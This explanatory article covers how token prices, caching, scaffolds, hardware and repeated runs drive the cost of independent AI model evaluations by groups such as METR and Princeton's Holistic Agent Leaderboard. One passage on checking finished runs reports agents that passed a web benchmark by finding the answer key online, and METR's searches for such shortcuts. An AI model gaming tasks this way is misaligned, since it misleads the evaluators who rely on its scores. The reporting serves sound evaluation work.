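# How compute and API costs limit which AI models independent testers evaluate

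## How independent testing works and where money enters

Independent testing of AI models is evaluation by an organisation that did not build the model and that publishes the result under its own name. Developers also test their own models and usually publish the scores on launch day. Outside testers repeat some of those tests, add others, and apply the same procedure to models from rival companies. In most cases they pay to use the developer's model like any other customer. Tests made of short questions can be cheap, but tests that give the model a computer and a long task often are not. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, puts some of these at thousands of dollars for one model on one test. The price of running a model therefore affects whether anyone outside the company tests it.

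### One small task

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them, and it is useful because every model gets the same tasks. In one task, a model might have to repair a short program that adds up a list of invoices but crashes whenever the list has a blank line. A script then runs the repaired program on a few lists that the model has never seen and records a pass or a fail.

The model takes in the task as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most testers reach it through an API, a paid interface that lets outside software send text to a developer's model and receive its output. The provider charges one price per million tokens read (input) and another, normally higher, per million tokens written (output). Many current models also produce reasoning tokens, text that they write while working towards an answer, and providers usually bill this text as output even when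 they hide it from the customer. Two models with identical price lists can therefore cost different amounts on the invoice program. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* notes that, in its own cost figures, the model that writes more reasoning costs more per task. Many providers also offer an effort setting, which affects the bill by controlling how long a model reasons before it answers.

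Some benchmarks require a single reply. In an agent run, the model works through one task over many steps. For example, it may list the files, open a program, run it, get an error message, change a line and run the program again. A language model only produces text, so other software, which testers call the scaffold, has to carry out the commands and return the output. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) defines the scaffold as the prompts, tools and control logic that allow a language model to do such tasks.

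At each step, the scaffold normally sends the model the full record of the run so far, because the model keeps nothing between calls. If the instructions and program total 2,000 tokens and each step adds 500, the record is 17,000 tokens long after 30 steps, but the provider has processed almost 280,000 input tokens because each call includes the earlier parts again. Prompt caching, a discount on input tokens the provider already processed in an earlier step, reduces the charge for this repeated input but doesn't eliminate it. The bug in this example, a blank line in an invoice list, is an easy one. On the harder benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues ran, agents often used hundreds of thousands of tokens on a single attempt.

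A pass is one attempt by one model at every task in a benchmark. The same model may solve a task on one try and fail it on the next, so many testers repeat each task to see how much of a score is due to chance. Adding two repeats of every task roughly triples the token bill of a single pass.

### Who the testers are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what leading AI agents can do and examines whether the companies building them could lose control of them. It is best known for the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports tests of public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research.

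Epoch AI, a research group funded mainly by philanthropic grants and donations, runs some benchmarks in-house and gathers results for others from outside sources, so readers can look up many models in one place. A Princeton University team and outside collaborators run the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which reports what agents cost and how often they succeed on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring how reliable agents are.

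Two other organisations publish model scores. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, compares models on quality, speed and price. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that combines nine evaluations into a single score. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. Its ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a system can learn something it has not seen before, using puzzles and, in the newest version, small interactive games.

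### From release to result

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one such evaluation step by step, and other testers go through much the same stages.

Independent testing starts with getting access to the model. For a public model from a large developer, testers may only need to open an account, though METR and ARC Prize, which have secret tasks, also want the provider to promise not to retain any of the data. With models that are not yet public, testers must deal with access controls and debug unfamiliar API behaviour. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, they must either run the model on rented hardware or find a company that hosts it correctly. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swapped the model behind a name without notice, and that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, could by default serve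 differently compressed versions of a model under one name. Nearly all of the cost of this stage is staff time rather than tokens, and developers sometimes waive the price of tokens for later stages. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but makes heavy use of donated tokens, meaning model use that developers provide free.

Getting a model, scaffold and benchmark to run together takes engineering work. Before the Princeton group wrote shared software for it, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week; the group says its software cut this to hours. Setups can break later, as several scaffolds did when OpenAI removed an API option for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Testers also pay for hardware, because each agent run needs a computer to work on, usually a virtual one that the tester can wipe afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues rented hundreds of these at a time, since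 a single benchmark could take weeks if the runs went one after another. They name that delay, which has little to do with token prices, as a reason leaderboards often lack the latest models.

Testers then turn to elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, scaffold and limits until a model performs at its best. METR does this on a small set of practice tasks that it keeps apart from the tasks that count. Using few tasks keeps the token bill down, and most of the expense is paying skilled people to work out why a run failed. Readers can't easily tell from a published score whether this stage was cut short, though doing so can change the score considerably. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of errands on websites, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another. A tester who can afford to try only one of the two will give one company's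 models an advantage.

Tokens are the main cost once the full runs begin. The bill is roughly the number of tasks, times the attempts at each, times the tokens per attempt, times the price per token. METR launches about 1,000 agent runs for one model, and Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 across nine models. The clearest documented case of a test skipped because of cost also comes from this stage. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model in their study, on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half of what all their other runs had cost. They ran the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead. Some benchmarks also have hardware costs, which donated tokens cannot cover. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering problems, allows up to eight hours per problem on one to six high-end graphics processors, according to Hugging Face.

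Testers have to check a finished run before relying on its result, because agents can pass a task without doing it. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on one web benchmark in which the agent had located the answer key online. METR searches its runs for such shortcuts with keywords and language models, and several people review what the search flags. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. This checking mostly takes staff time, and it sometimes shows that the money for the runs was wasted. The Princeton group had already paid for a large batch of runs on a customer-service benchmark when it analyzed the logs and found real test questions among the examples in the scaffold, so it discarded those results.

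Other tasks have no automatic check. In METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's own researchers scored these and judged none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. This kind of grading takes expert time for each model tested. Artificial Analysis instead uses language models from several developers for much of its grading, so it pays for tokens rather than staff time.

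Human comparison data fall somewhat outside this sequence because the tester pays for them once per task and can then reuse them for every model. For most of its tasks, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions as the agents and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Longer tasks cost more, since each attempt at a 16-hour task takes two working days of a professional's time, whether or not it succeeds. Spending more on tokens does not help when models outgrow a set of tasks. In the summer of 2026, METR still warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, and Newsroom America describes their human times as estimates.

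Publishing a result costs little beyond the time of the people who write it up, but a publisher's rules can still exclude expensive systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, for example, shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. METR estimates that the whole process takes one to two weeks or more. Its 1,000 or so runs should in theory finish in about a day, and the rest of the time goes to set-up, restarts, repairing broken tasks and review. Once the data are public, others can build on them cheaply. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) checked METR's method using statistics, without new agent runs. The paper recomputed time horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

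### Where cost could decide

At different steps, cost could lead testers to skip a model, test it late or test it less thoroughly. For Claude Opus 4.1, cost was the deciding factor at the full runs. Delays seem to depend more on staff time, at least on METR's timetable, where the runs take up the smallest part of the schedule. The effect on thoroughness is the hardest to judge from outside, because a tester who makes one attempt per task or skips the highest effort setting still has a score to publish.

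Hugging Face argues in its article that academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists now reach the limits of their budgets before technical limits when they try to test the most advanced agents. The article's long list of prices shows that the tests are expensive, but it includes little direct evidence of groups that tried and had to give up. Testers' own explanations tend to be vaguer. METR cites "limited capacity", which can cover both staff and money. Some gaps in testing have other causes. The developer may offer no API, as Epoch AI notes of PaLM and Gopher, two older models from Google and DeepMind. An open-weight model may have no stable host, or no tester may be interested.

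### Why coverage matters

Scores that developers publish for their own models are hard to compare. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the same benchmark on the same model 16 times and got a mean of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. It attributes such differences to evaluation settings and says that published scores often omit the prompt used, so nobody can trace the gap exactly. Agents were even harder to compare. Kapoor and colleagues chose nine benchmarks, and earlier work had tested four or more of their models with the same scaffold on only two of them.

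Companies' claims about risk are also hard to compare. Many developers have adopted policies that tie stronger safeguards to higher measured capability, an approach METR helped to prototype, but each company sets its own thresholds and chooses its own tests for them. Determining whether one company's "high" is above or below another's requires a single measure for both. METR's time horizon provides one, on a scale of human working hours, and Artificial Analysis provides another by running every model under identical conditions.

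METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and in August 2026 its page named recent releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI that had no time horizon. Gaps caused by money are not random, because a spending cap excludes the most expensive models first. Those are often the ones their developers present as the strongest, so a chart without them can understate the best available performance. A run that stops partway can also mislead. ARC Prize counts tasks that a model did not complete as wrong on its ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, so readers see a low score where part of the test is missing.

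## What one evaluation costs

The bill for one pass has three parts, which are tokens, machines and grading:

*cost of a pass = tasks × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + machines + grading*

Running a model on a test made of short questions can cost very little. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running dozens of models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Among the models that at some point offered the best score for their price, the median cost of one run through the test was 8 cents. Larger test suites can cost much more. HELM, a suite of 42 test scenarios that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost between $85 and $10,926 per model in API fees, according to Hugging Face.

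Computing hardware can cost as much as the tokens. OpenAI built MLE-Bench from 75 competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to train the best model on a given dataset. The agent gets 24 hours on a graphics processor for each competition, so one pass takes 1,800 processor-hours. Hugging Face puts the cost of a pass with o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, at roughly $5,500, of which $2,700 is for the processors and about $2,800 is for tokens. METR's RE-Bench needs 56 to 336 hours on more powerful processors, which comes to $140 to $840 at Hugging Face's rates, excluding tokens.

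Grading adds little to the cost of an evaluation when a script can check the answers, but it can add a lot when a script can't. In OpenAI's PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a language model grades the attempts against 8,316 criteria. Hugging Face puts the cost of the agent's tokens at about $400 per paper with OpenAI's o1, or $8,000 for all 20. Grading with the smaller o3-mini adds $66 per paper, or $1,320 in total. Grading with o1 would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, which is about twice the cost of the agent's attempts.

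A benchmark that doesn't use an agent can still require a lot of input text and grading. GDP.pdf, which is part of Artificial Analysis's index, has 100 questions about professional documents that total 4,592 pages. Artificial Analysis runs each question five times, giving the model the full text of the relevant document each time. The questions have 1,275 grading criteria in total, so evaluating one model requires 6,375 judgements.

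### Why long runs cost so much

Because the scaffold resends the whole record at every step, the total input of an agent run depends on three numbers. Let *s* be the number of tokens in the starting prompt, *d* the number that each step adds to the record, and *n* the number of steps. The model takes in *s* tokens at the first step, *s + d* at the second, *s + 2d* at the third, and *s + (n − 1)d* at the last. Adding these up gives:

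*total input = n·s + d·n(n − 1)/2*

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. Once the record is much longer than the starting prompt, doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the input.

Suppose the starting prompt is 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, half written by the model and half returned by its tools. The model processes the whole record again at each step, so over 50 steps the starting prompt accounts for 250,000 input tokens and the added text for 2,450,000. The total input is 2.7 million tokens, about 26 times the length of the finished 105,000-token record, while the model writes only 50,000. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the input costs $10.80 and the output $1.00, so one run costs $11.80 and a benchmark of 100 such tasks costs about $1,180.

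Prompt caching removes most of this cost. Only 103,000 of the 2.7 million input tokens are new to the model, and they cost 41 cents at full price. The model has already processed the other 2,597,000, which cost $1.04 if the provider charges a tenth of the full price for them. With $1.00 for output, the run costs about $2.45, and 100 tasks cost about $245.

These round prices are close to what developers charged in 2026. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at $5 for input and $25 for output, with a 90% discount on cached input and a 25% surcharge on text the first time it is stored. The example run would cost $14.75 on Opus 5 without caching and $3.19 with it. The stored copy lasts five minutes, so an agent that starts a six-minute test suite can lose the discount on its next call. Near the end of the example run, one lapse adds about 58 cents.

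Cache terms can matter more than the list price. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model at $10 and $50 per million input and output tokens, twice the prices of Opus 5, but with a 98% cache discount. Excluding any surcharge for storing text in the cache, the example run costs about $4.05 on Fable 5.1, about a third more than the $3.06 it costs on Opus 5. Without caching, the run would cost exactly twice as much on Fable 5.1 as on Opus 5.

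The length of the run and the amount of text per step have similarly large effects on cost. The table shows the original example with one variable changed at a time, at $4 and $20 per million tokens.

| Run | Input tokens | Cost without cache discount | Cost if reread tokens are a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps, 2,000 new tokens per step | 2.7 million | $11.80 | $2.45 |
| 100 steps | 10.4 million | $43.60 | $6.89 |
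| Tools return 7,000 tokens per step, up from 1,000 | 10.05 million | $41.20 | $6.45 |
| Model also writes 3,000 reasoning tokens per step, which the scaffold leaves out of the record | 2.7 million | $14.80 | $5.45 |

Caching lowers the cost of input that is reread, but not the cost of output. In the first row, output makes up 8% of the cost without caching and 41% with it. Reasoning tokens therefore add about a quarter to the cost of the run without caching and more than double it with caching.

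### What testers have measured

The fullest public price list for agent benchmarks comes from the EvalEval Coalition, which collects evaluation results in a shared format. Hugging Face published it in April 2026. Most of the list's price ranges come from runs on Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. The medians in the table below are from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which analyses cost data from the same leaderboard.

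| Benchmark | What one pass covers | Cost of one pass | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 customer-service cases | $0.31 to $180 | $22 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | reproducing the results of 45 papers | $2 to $510 | $66 |
| SciCode | 65 scientific programming problems | $0.12 to $625 | $67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 real software bugs | $4 to $1,600 | $163 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 errands on websites | $5 to $1,610 | $276 |
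| GAIA | 165 questions that require tools such as a web browser | $7.80 to $2,829 | $140 |
| PaperBench Code-Dev | 20 papers, writing the code without running it | about $4,200 | – |
| MLE-Bench | 75 Kaggle competitions | about $5,500 | – |
| PaperBench | 20 papers, in full | about $9,500 | – |

The figures for the first six benchmarks are recorded costs, while the last three are estimates that Hugging Face built from published token counts and hourly rental rates for a single model. OpenAI made the Code-Dev version of PaperBench because many groups could not afford the full one. Ndzomga notes that the highest GAIA figure does not account for caching, which cut the bill by almost four-fifths in the worked example.

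The median costs add up to $734 for the six benchmarks, or $790 with USACO, a programming benchmark that Ndzomga also lists. A model that was the most expensive on all seven would cost $7,630 to test. A tester with a few thousand dollars can therefore afford to run the full set on several ordinary models, or part of it on one expensive model.

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on the 21,730 agent runs in their original study, or $1.84 per run. A single paper in PaperBench costs about $475, so that low average mostly reflects which benchmarks they chose. Ndzomga later counted 242 passes on the leaderboard, which cost about $46,000 in total. Ndzomga took the costs from the leaderboard's own records, so the two totals agree largely because they count many of the same runs, although Hugging Face presents the second as an independent reproduction. A single $2,829 pass on GAIA accounted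 for about 6% of Ndzomga's total.

The highest costs on the Princeton leaderboard come from models that were new in 2025. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports newer figures, collected in June 2026 from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that runs every model with the same scaffold and records the cost of each pass. A pass over the full SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 bugs, cost $715 with a model listed as Claude 5, $760 with GPT-5.5 and $935 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, or less than $2 per bug. Claude Opus 4.1 at high effort had cost $32 per bug on the Princeton leaderboard's 50-bug version. Opus 4.1's list price of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens explains part of the difference, but the scaffolds also differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the model.

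The OpenHands scaffold is the same for every model, so cost differences within its table come from the models, but the ranking changes between benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost more than GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 on SWE-bench Verified but less than either on Commit0, a set of 54 tasks in which the agent writes a software library. Commit0 cost $64 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, $300 for GPT-5.5 and $674 for Claude 5. On GAIA, Claude 5 cost $1,305 and GPT-5.5 cost $122. On SWE-bench Multimodal, whose bug reports include images, the three models' costs ranged from $641 to $2,270. Models differ in how many steps they take and how much they write, and both vary with the type of task. A low bill can also mean that a model gave up early, which can't be determined from the cost figures. Testers with a fixed budget therefore can't easily predict a new model's cost from its results on another benchmark.

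### What the scaffold adds

Even with one model and one set of tasks, the scaffold can change the cost many times over because it controls most of the quantities in the formula, including the length of the starting prompt, the maximum number of steps, and how much of a web page or error log goes into the record. In the worked example, a scaffold that passes on 7,000 tokens of tool output per step costs $41.20 without caching, compared with $11.80 for one that trims the output to 1,000. A scaffold can also shorten the record. If it never sent more than 25,000 tokens, the uncached cost would fall to $5.56, but the model would lose access to its earlier steps.

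The scaffold also determines whether the tester gets the cache discount. Providers generally apply it only to text that matches an earlier request from the first token on. If a scaffold puts the current time at the top of the prompt, no call matches an earlier one, and the tester pays full price for the whole record. With the same model, prices and number of steps, the cost is $2.45 with a scaffold that trims output and keeps the cache working, and $41.20, about 17 times as much, with one that does neither.

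A project called Exgentic spent $22,000 running different agent configurations on the same tasks and found a 33-fold spread in cost, which Hugging Face attributes to the choice of scaffold. Ndzomga reports a wider range on SWE-bench Verified, from 8 cents to $32 per task, but differences in model prices also contribute to that 400-fold spread. Among the models on the Princeton leaderboard, input to Claude Opus 4.1 costs 150 times as much as input to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

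Higher spending on agents often did not raise accuracy. On GAIA, the Princeton group's general-purpose scaffold with OpenAI's o3 at medium effort cost $2,828 and solved 28.5% of the tasks, while another agent solved 57.6% for $1,686. On Online Mind2Web, the Browser-Use scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and reached 40%, while the SeeAct scaffold with GPT-5 at medium effort cost $171 and reached 42%. The two Mind2Web agents differed in both model and scaffold, so the results don't show which accounted for the extra cost, but a tester could have had a similar score for about a ninth of the price. Hugging Face also cites CLEAR, a 2025 study of six agents on 300 business tasks, in which the most accurate configurations cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much as others that performed comparably.

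Part of the explanation is that stuck agents keep running up costs. Shi and colleagues describe agents that retry the same edit and get the same error message, with each step costing more than the last because the record is longer. Agents can also continue after they have succeeded. In one run that Shi and colleagues traced, the agent made its only source code change, a correct one-line fix, at step 23 but kept testing until step 45.

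Cost and accuracy are more closely linked on short questions than on agent tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that models that cost more to run generally scored higher on GPQA Diamond. When they held the cost of running the benchmark constant, the yearly improvement among the best-value models fell by about half. Holding cost constant had a smaller effect on SWE-bench Verified and on a set of competition mathematics problems. The poor return on extra spending that Hugging Face reports therefore applies mostly to agents, which use a large share of their tokens on rereading and on steps that lead nowhere.

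### What reasoning adds

Reasoning models made even question-and-answer tests expensive. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* (2025), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported what Artificial Analysis had paid to run seven popular benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, used about 5.5 million tokens and cost $109. OpenAI's o1 used more than 44 million and cost $2,767. o1 needed about eight times as many tokens and each token cost more, so the bill was about 25 times as high. Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 on twelve reasoning models, or about $433 each, and about $2,400 on more than 80 models without reasoning, or less than $30 each.

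The most extreme case from that period is o3, which OpenAI ran at a high setting on ARC-AGI in December 2024. Gundlach and colleagues put the cost at about $3,000 per task, although each puzzle fits on a single page.

Token counts alone do not predict the cost of an evaluation. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, another DeepLearning.AI article, Claude Opus 4.5 used 48 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis' index in late 2025 and GPT-5.1 used 81 million, but Opus 4.5 cost more ($1,498 compared with $859). In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" effort setting used about 40% fewer output tokens than its predecessor but cost about 20% more to run. A week later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that xAI's Grok 4.3 used more output tokens than the previous version but cost about 20% less, at $395 for the whole index.

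The gap in evaluation cost between the most expensive models and the rest has widened. When Artificial Analysis released version 4.0 of its index, The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported that GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" setting was the most expensive model to run, at $2,322. By June 2026, a full run of Claude Fable 5 cost $9,940, according to The Decoder, twice the $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable 5's score was 5.7% higher. These totals may overstate what a tester who uses caching would pay, because Artificial Analysis (2026) began to include the effect of cached input on cost only later that month, in version 4.1. It also began to report an average cost per task, then calculated as the total bill divided by the number of tasks.

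Models with the same score on the new measure can differ widely in cost. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 53, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model, and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 42, at $0.25 and $1.40 per task. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 38 at $0.18 per task, about one-fortieth of Fable 5.1's cost.

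More reasoning also stops raising scores at some point. The Decoder reported in July that Vals.ai, another testing firm, ran Claude Opus 5 on a programming benchmark at all five of the model's effort settings. The score rose from 76.7% at the lowest setting to 89.8% at the third, then slipped to about 88% at the two highest, which cost much more.

### Cheaper tokens and more expensive tests

Token prices have been falling for years. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested whether this is making evaluation cheap, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens that Epoch AI's runs had used on three benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified) by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, which they recovered from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' pages.

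They then fitted a regression that predicts the logarithm of a pass's cost from the model's score and the date. The date's coefficient gives the rate at which the cost of a fixed score changes. For the main estimate, they left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer would have no reason to choose it. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 per year, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On the mathematics problems, it fell by a factor of 11.7 per year. On SWE-bench Verified, it fell by a factor of 4.7 per year, but that estimate uses 13 data points and its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are also consistent with no decline. Including every model gave slower declines on all three benchmarks.

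Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the record-holding model on each benchmark over time and found that the cost of running it rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. The evidence for this is thinner because few models ever hold a record. The samples contain seven models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other two benchmarks, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its speed.

Both trends can hold because a newer, cheaper model can match last year's best score, while getting this year's best score means paying for a larger model or more reasoning, and often both. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

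Longer agent runs strengthen this effect. Suppose prices in the worked example fall to a quarter of their previous level, $1 and $5 per million tokens, while a better model can keep working for 200 steps on a harder task. Without caching, the cost of the old 50-step task falls from $11.80 to $2.95, but the 200-step task costs $41.80. With caching, the old task falls from $2.45 to 61 cents, and the new one costs $5.44. In both cases, a tester who wants to see what the new model can do pays more than twice what the old task cost before the price cut.

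Independent testers who cover new releases mostly pay to test record holders and their close rivals, so they benefit less from falling prices than ordinary customers do. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running these benchmarks, across models of all scores, had stayed level or risen. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified was roughly constant, but for some individual models it had reached thousands of dollars.

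Data from 2026 support the first trend. In July, about a month after Claude Fable 5 appeared on its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol offered similar intelligence at roughly a third of the cost. The second trend is less regular. The cost of the most expensive model on the index rose from $2,322 to $9,940 in the first half of the year, but GPT-6 Astra then matched Fable 5.1's score at less than half the cost per task. How much a tester pays for a top score now depends heavily on which company made the model.

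Neither trend shows the effect of changing the test, because Gundlach and colleagues kept the benchmarks fixed, while testing organisations keep replacing theirs with harder ones. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 cost $2.03 per task on Artificial Analysis' index, according to The Decoder. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* listed $11.82 per task for the same model at the same token prices. By then the index had moved from version 4.1 to 5.0.1, which includes business projects where the agent can take up to 500 turns.

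Some of this increase may come from how Artificial Analysis calculates the average. It now uses a weighted average, and its 3,000 short factual questions count for 15% of the index, the same as its 91 business tasks. In a plain average, the short questions would make up more than half of all tasks and pull the figure down. Multiplying $11.82 by the number of tasks would therefore greatly overstate the bill. Output tokens give a safer lower limit. Opus 5 wrote 128 million of them during the November evaluation, which cost $3,200 at $25 per million, excluding input, rented machines and the models that grade the answers.

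## Repeated runs and effort settings

The prices in the last section are mostly for a single pass, and a second pass by the same model rarely gives exactly the same score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten passes over the 500 software bugs of SWE-bench Verified with each of twelve setups. The setups combined three open-weight models, two scaffolds and two temperatures (temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of each token). The best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup, and a tester who paid for only one pass could have published any of the ten scores.

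Small differences early in an agent run can grow, because the model's earlier output becomes part of its later input. In two runs on the same bug in Django, a framework for building websites, the model's first 93 tokens were identical. The wording then differed slightly. In one run the model searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and solved the bug.

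Both of these runs used a temperature of zero, which in theory removes chance. In practice, the servers that run a model still introduce tiny rounding differences, and Bjarnason and colleagues found no less variation at zero. Setting the temperature to zero also sometimes changed the scores a lot. With one scaffold, a coding model called DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic advises testers not to lower the temperature just to get steadier scores, since they would then be measuring a different behaviour.

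The models in the Swedish experiment solved between about a sixth and two-thirds of the bugs. The score of a model that solves nearly all of them has less room to vary, so the spread between runs may be smaller for the strongest current models on this benchmark.

### What repeats can fix

Chance affects a score in two ways. The model can be lucky or unlucky on a given task, and the benchmark can happen to contain tasks that suit the model or don't. Miller separates the two in a formula for the variance of an average score:

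*variance of the mean score = (between-task variance) / N + (within-task variance) / (N × k)*

Here *N* is the number of tasks and *k* is the number of runs on each task. Between-task variance measures how much the model's chance of success varies between tasks, and within-task variance measures how much its result varies between runs of the same task. Adding tasks reduces both terms, but adding runs per task reduces only the within-task term. The square root of the total is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the true one.

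METR published GPT-5's results on tasks that take skilled humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, near the model's time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. Suppose a benchmark has 100 such tasks and GPT-5 succeeds half the time on each task in the last third. Its true average is then 50%. Two-thirds of the tasks have success rates 50 points away from that average, so the between-task variance is 2/3 × 0.5² = 0.167. Only the last third varies between runs, and each of those tasks has a variance of 0.25, so the within-task variance is 1/3 × 0.25 = 0.083. The table gives the resulting standard errors in percentage points.

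| What the score should describe | One run per task | Six runs per task | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wider class of tasks that these 100 stand for | 5.0 | 4.25 | 4.1 |
| These 100 tasks only | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0 |

For the wider class of tasks, using six times the tokens to repeat the same 100 tasks reduces the standard error by less than one point. Using the same 600 runs on 600 different tasks would reduce it to 2.0. If only these 100 tasks matter, the between-task term drops out and six runs of each cut the error by more than half. Reporting that a model solves 52% of a benchmark requires precision only on the benchmark's own tasks, but METR's time horizon describes how a model handles tasks of a certain length, so it requires precision across the wider class.

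New tasks are expensive, though. In a note on the limits of the time horizon, one of METR's researchers wrote that building tasks and timing humans on them were both "super expensive", and that the original paper had only about 170 tasks. If a tester knows what a task and a run cost, the formula gives the best split of a fixed budget:

*best number of runs per task = √[(within-task variance / between-task variance) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run)]*

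In the example, the first ratio is one half, so six runs per task are the best choice when a new task costs 72 times as much as a run, or $720 at $10 per run. A tester who will use the task on 20 models can spread its cost over all of them, so six runs are too many unless the task costs at least $14,400. Donated tokens favour more repeats because they lower the cost of a run but not of a task.

The uncertainty in METR's published estimates suggests that it has too few tasks. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the researcher's note, the intervals have usually spanned a factor of about two in each direction and have widened as models outgrow the benchmark, which has few tasks longer than two hours. Running the same tasks more often would do little to narrow the intervals. To measure the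 task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, according to the note.

The new tasks also have to differ from the old ones. Miller shows this with reading tests that ask several questions about the same passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of independent questions. On one such test, DROP, the correct standard error was about three times as large as the one calculated as if every question were independent.

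Repeated runs can help more on other benchmarks. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports five runs of GLM-5.1 on 32 test points. The model passed 15 points every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. If it passes those 16 half the time, within-task variance is larger than between-task variance, and six runs instead of one would cut the standard error for the wider class of tasks by about 30%, compared with 15% in the METR example. The developers chose a mid-range model because they expected its results to vary, so the share of points with mixed results may be lower for other models.

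Repeated runs are also more useful when a tester is comparing models. If two models take the same tasks and the same ones are hard for both, much of the between-task variance cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. In the METR example, if the two models had matching success rates on each task, the standard error of the difference would be 4.1 points with one run each and 1.7 with six. If the two scores were unrelated, it would be 7.1 and 6.0. The tasks that are hard for one model are only partly the same as those that are hard for another, so real comparisons fall in between.

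### How many runs testers make

Testers differ a lot in how often they repeat a task.

| Tester | Benchmark | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | GPQA Diamond and Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 16 for most models |
| Epoch AI | MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 8 for most models |
| METR | Time horizon tasks | 6 |
| Artificial Analysis | GDP.pdf (questions about professional documents) | 5 |
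| Kapoor and colleagues | Nine agent benchmarks | 1 |

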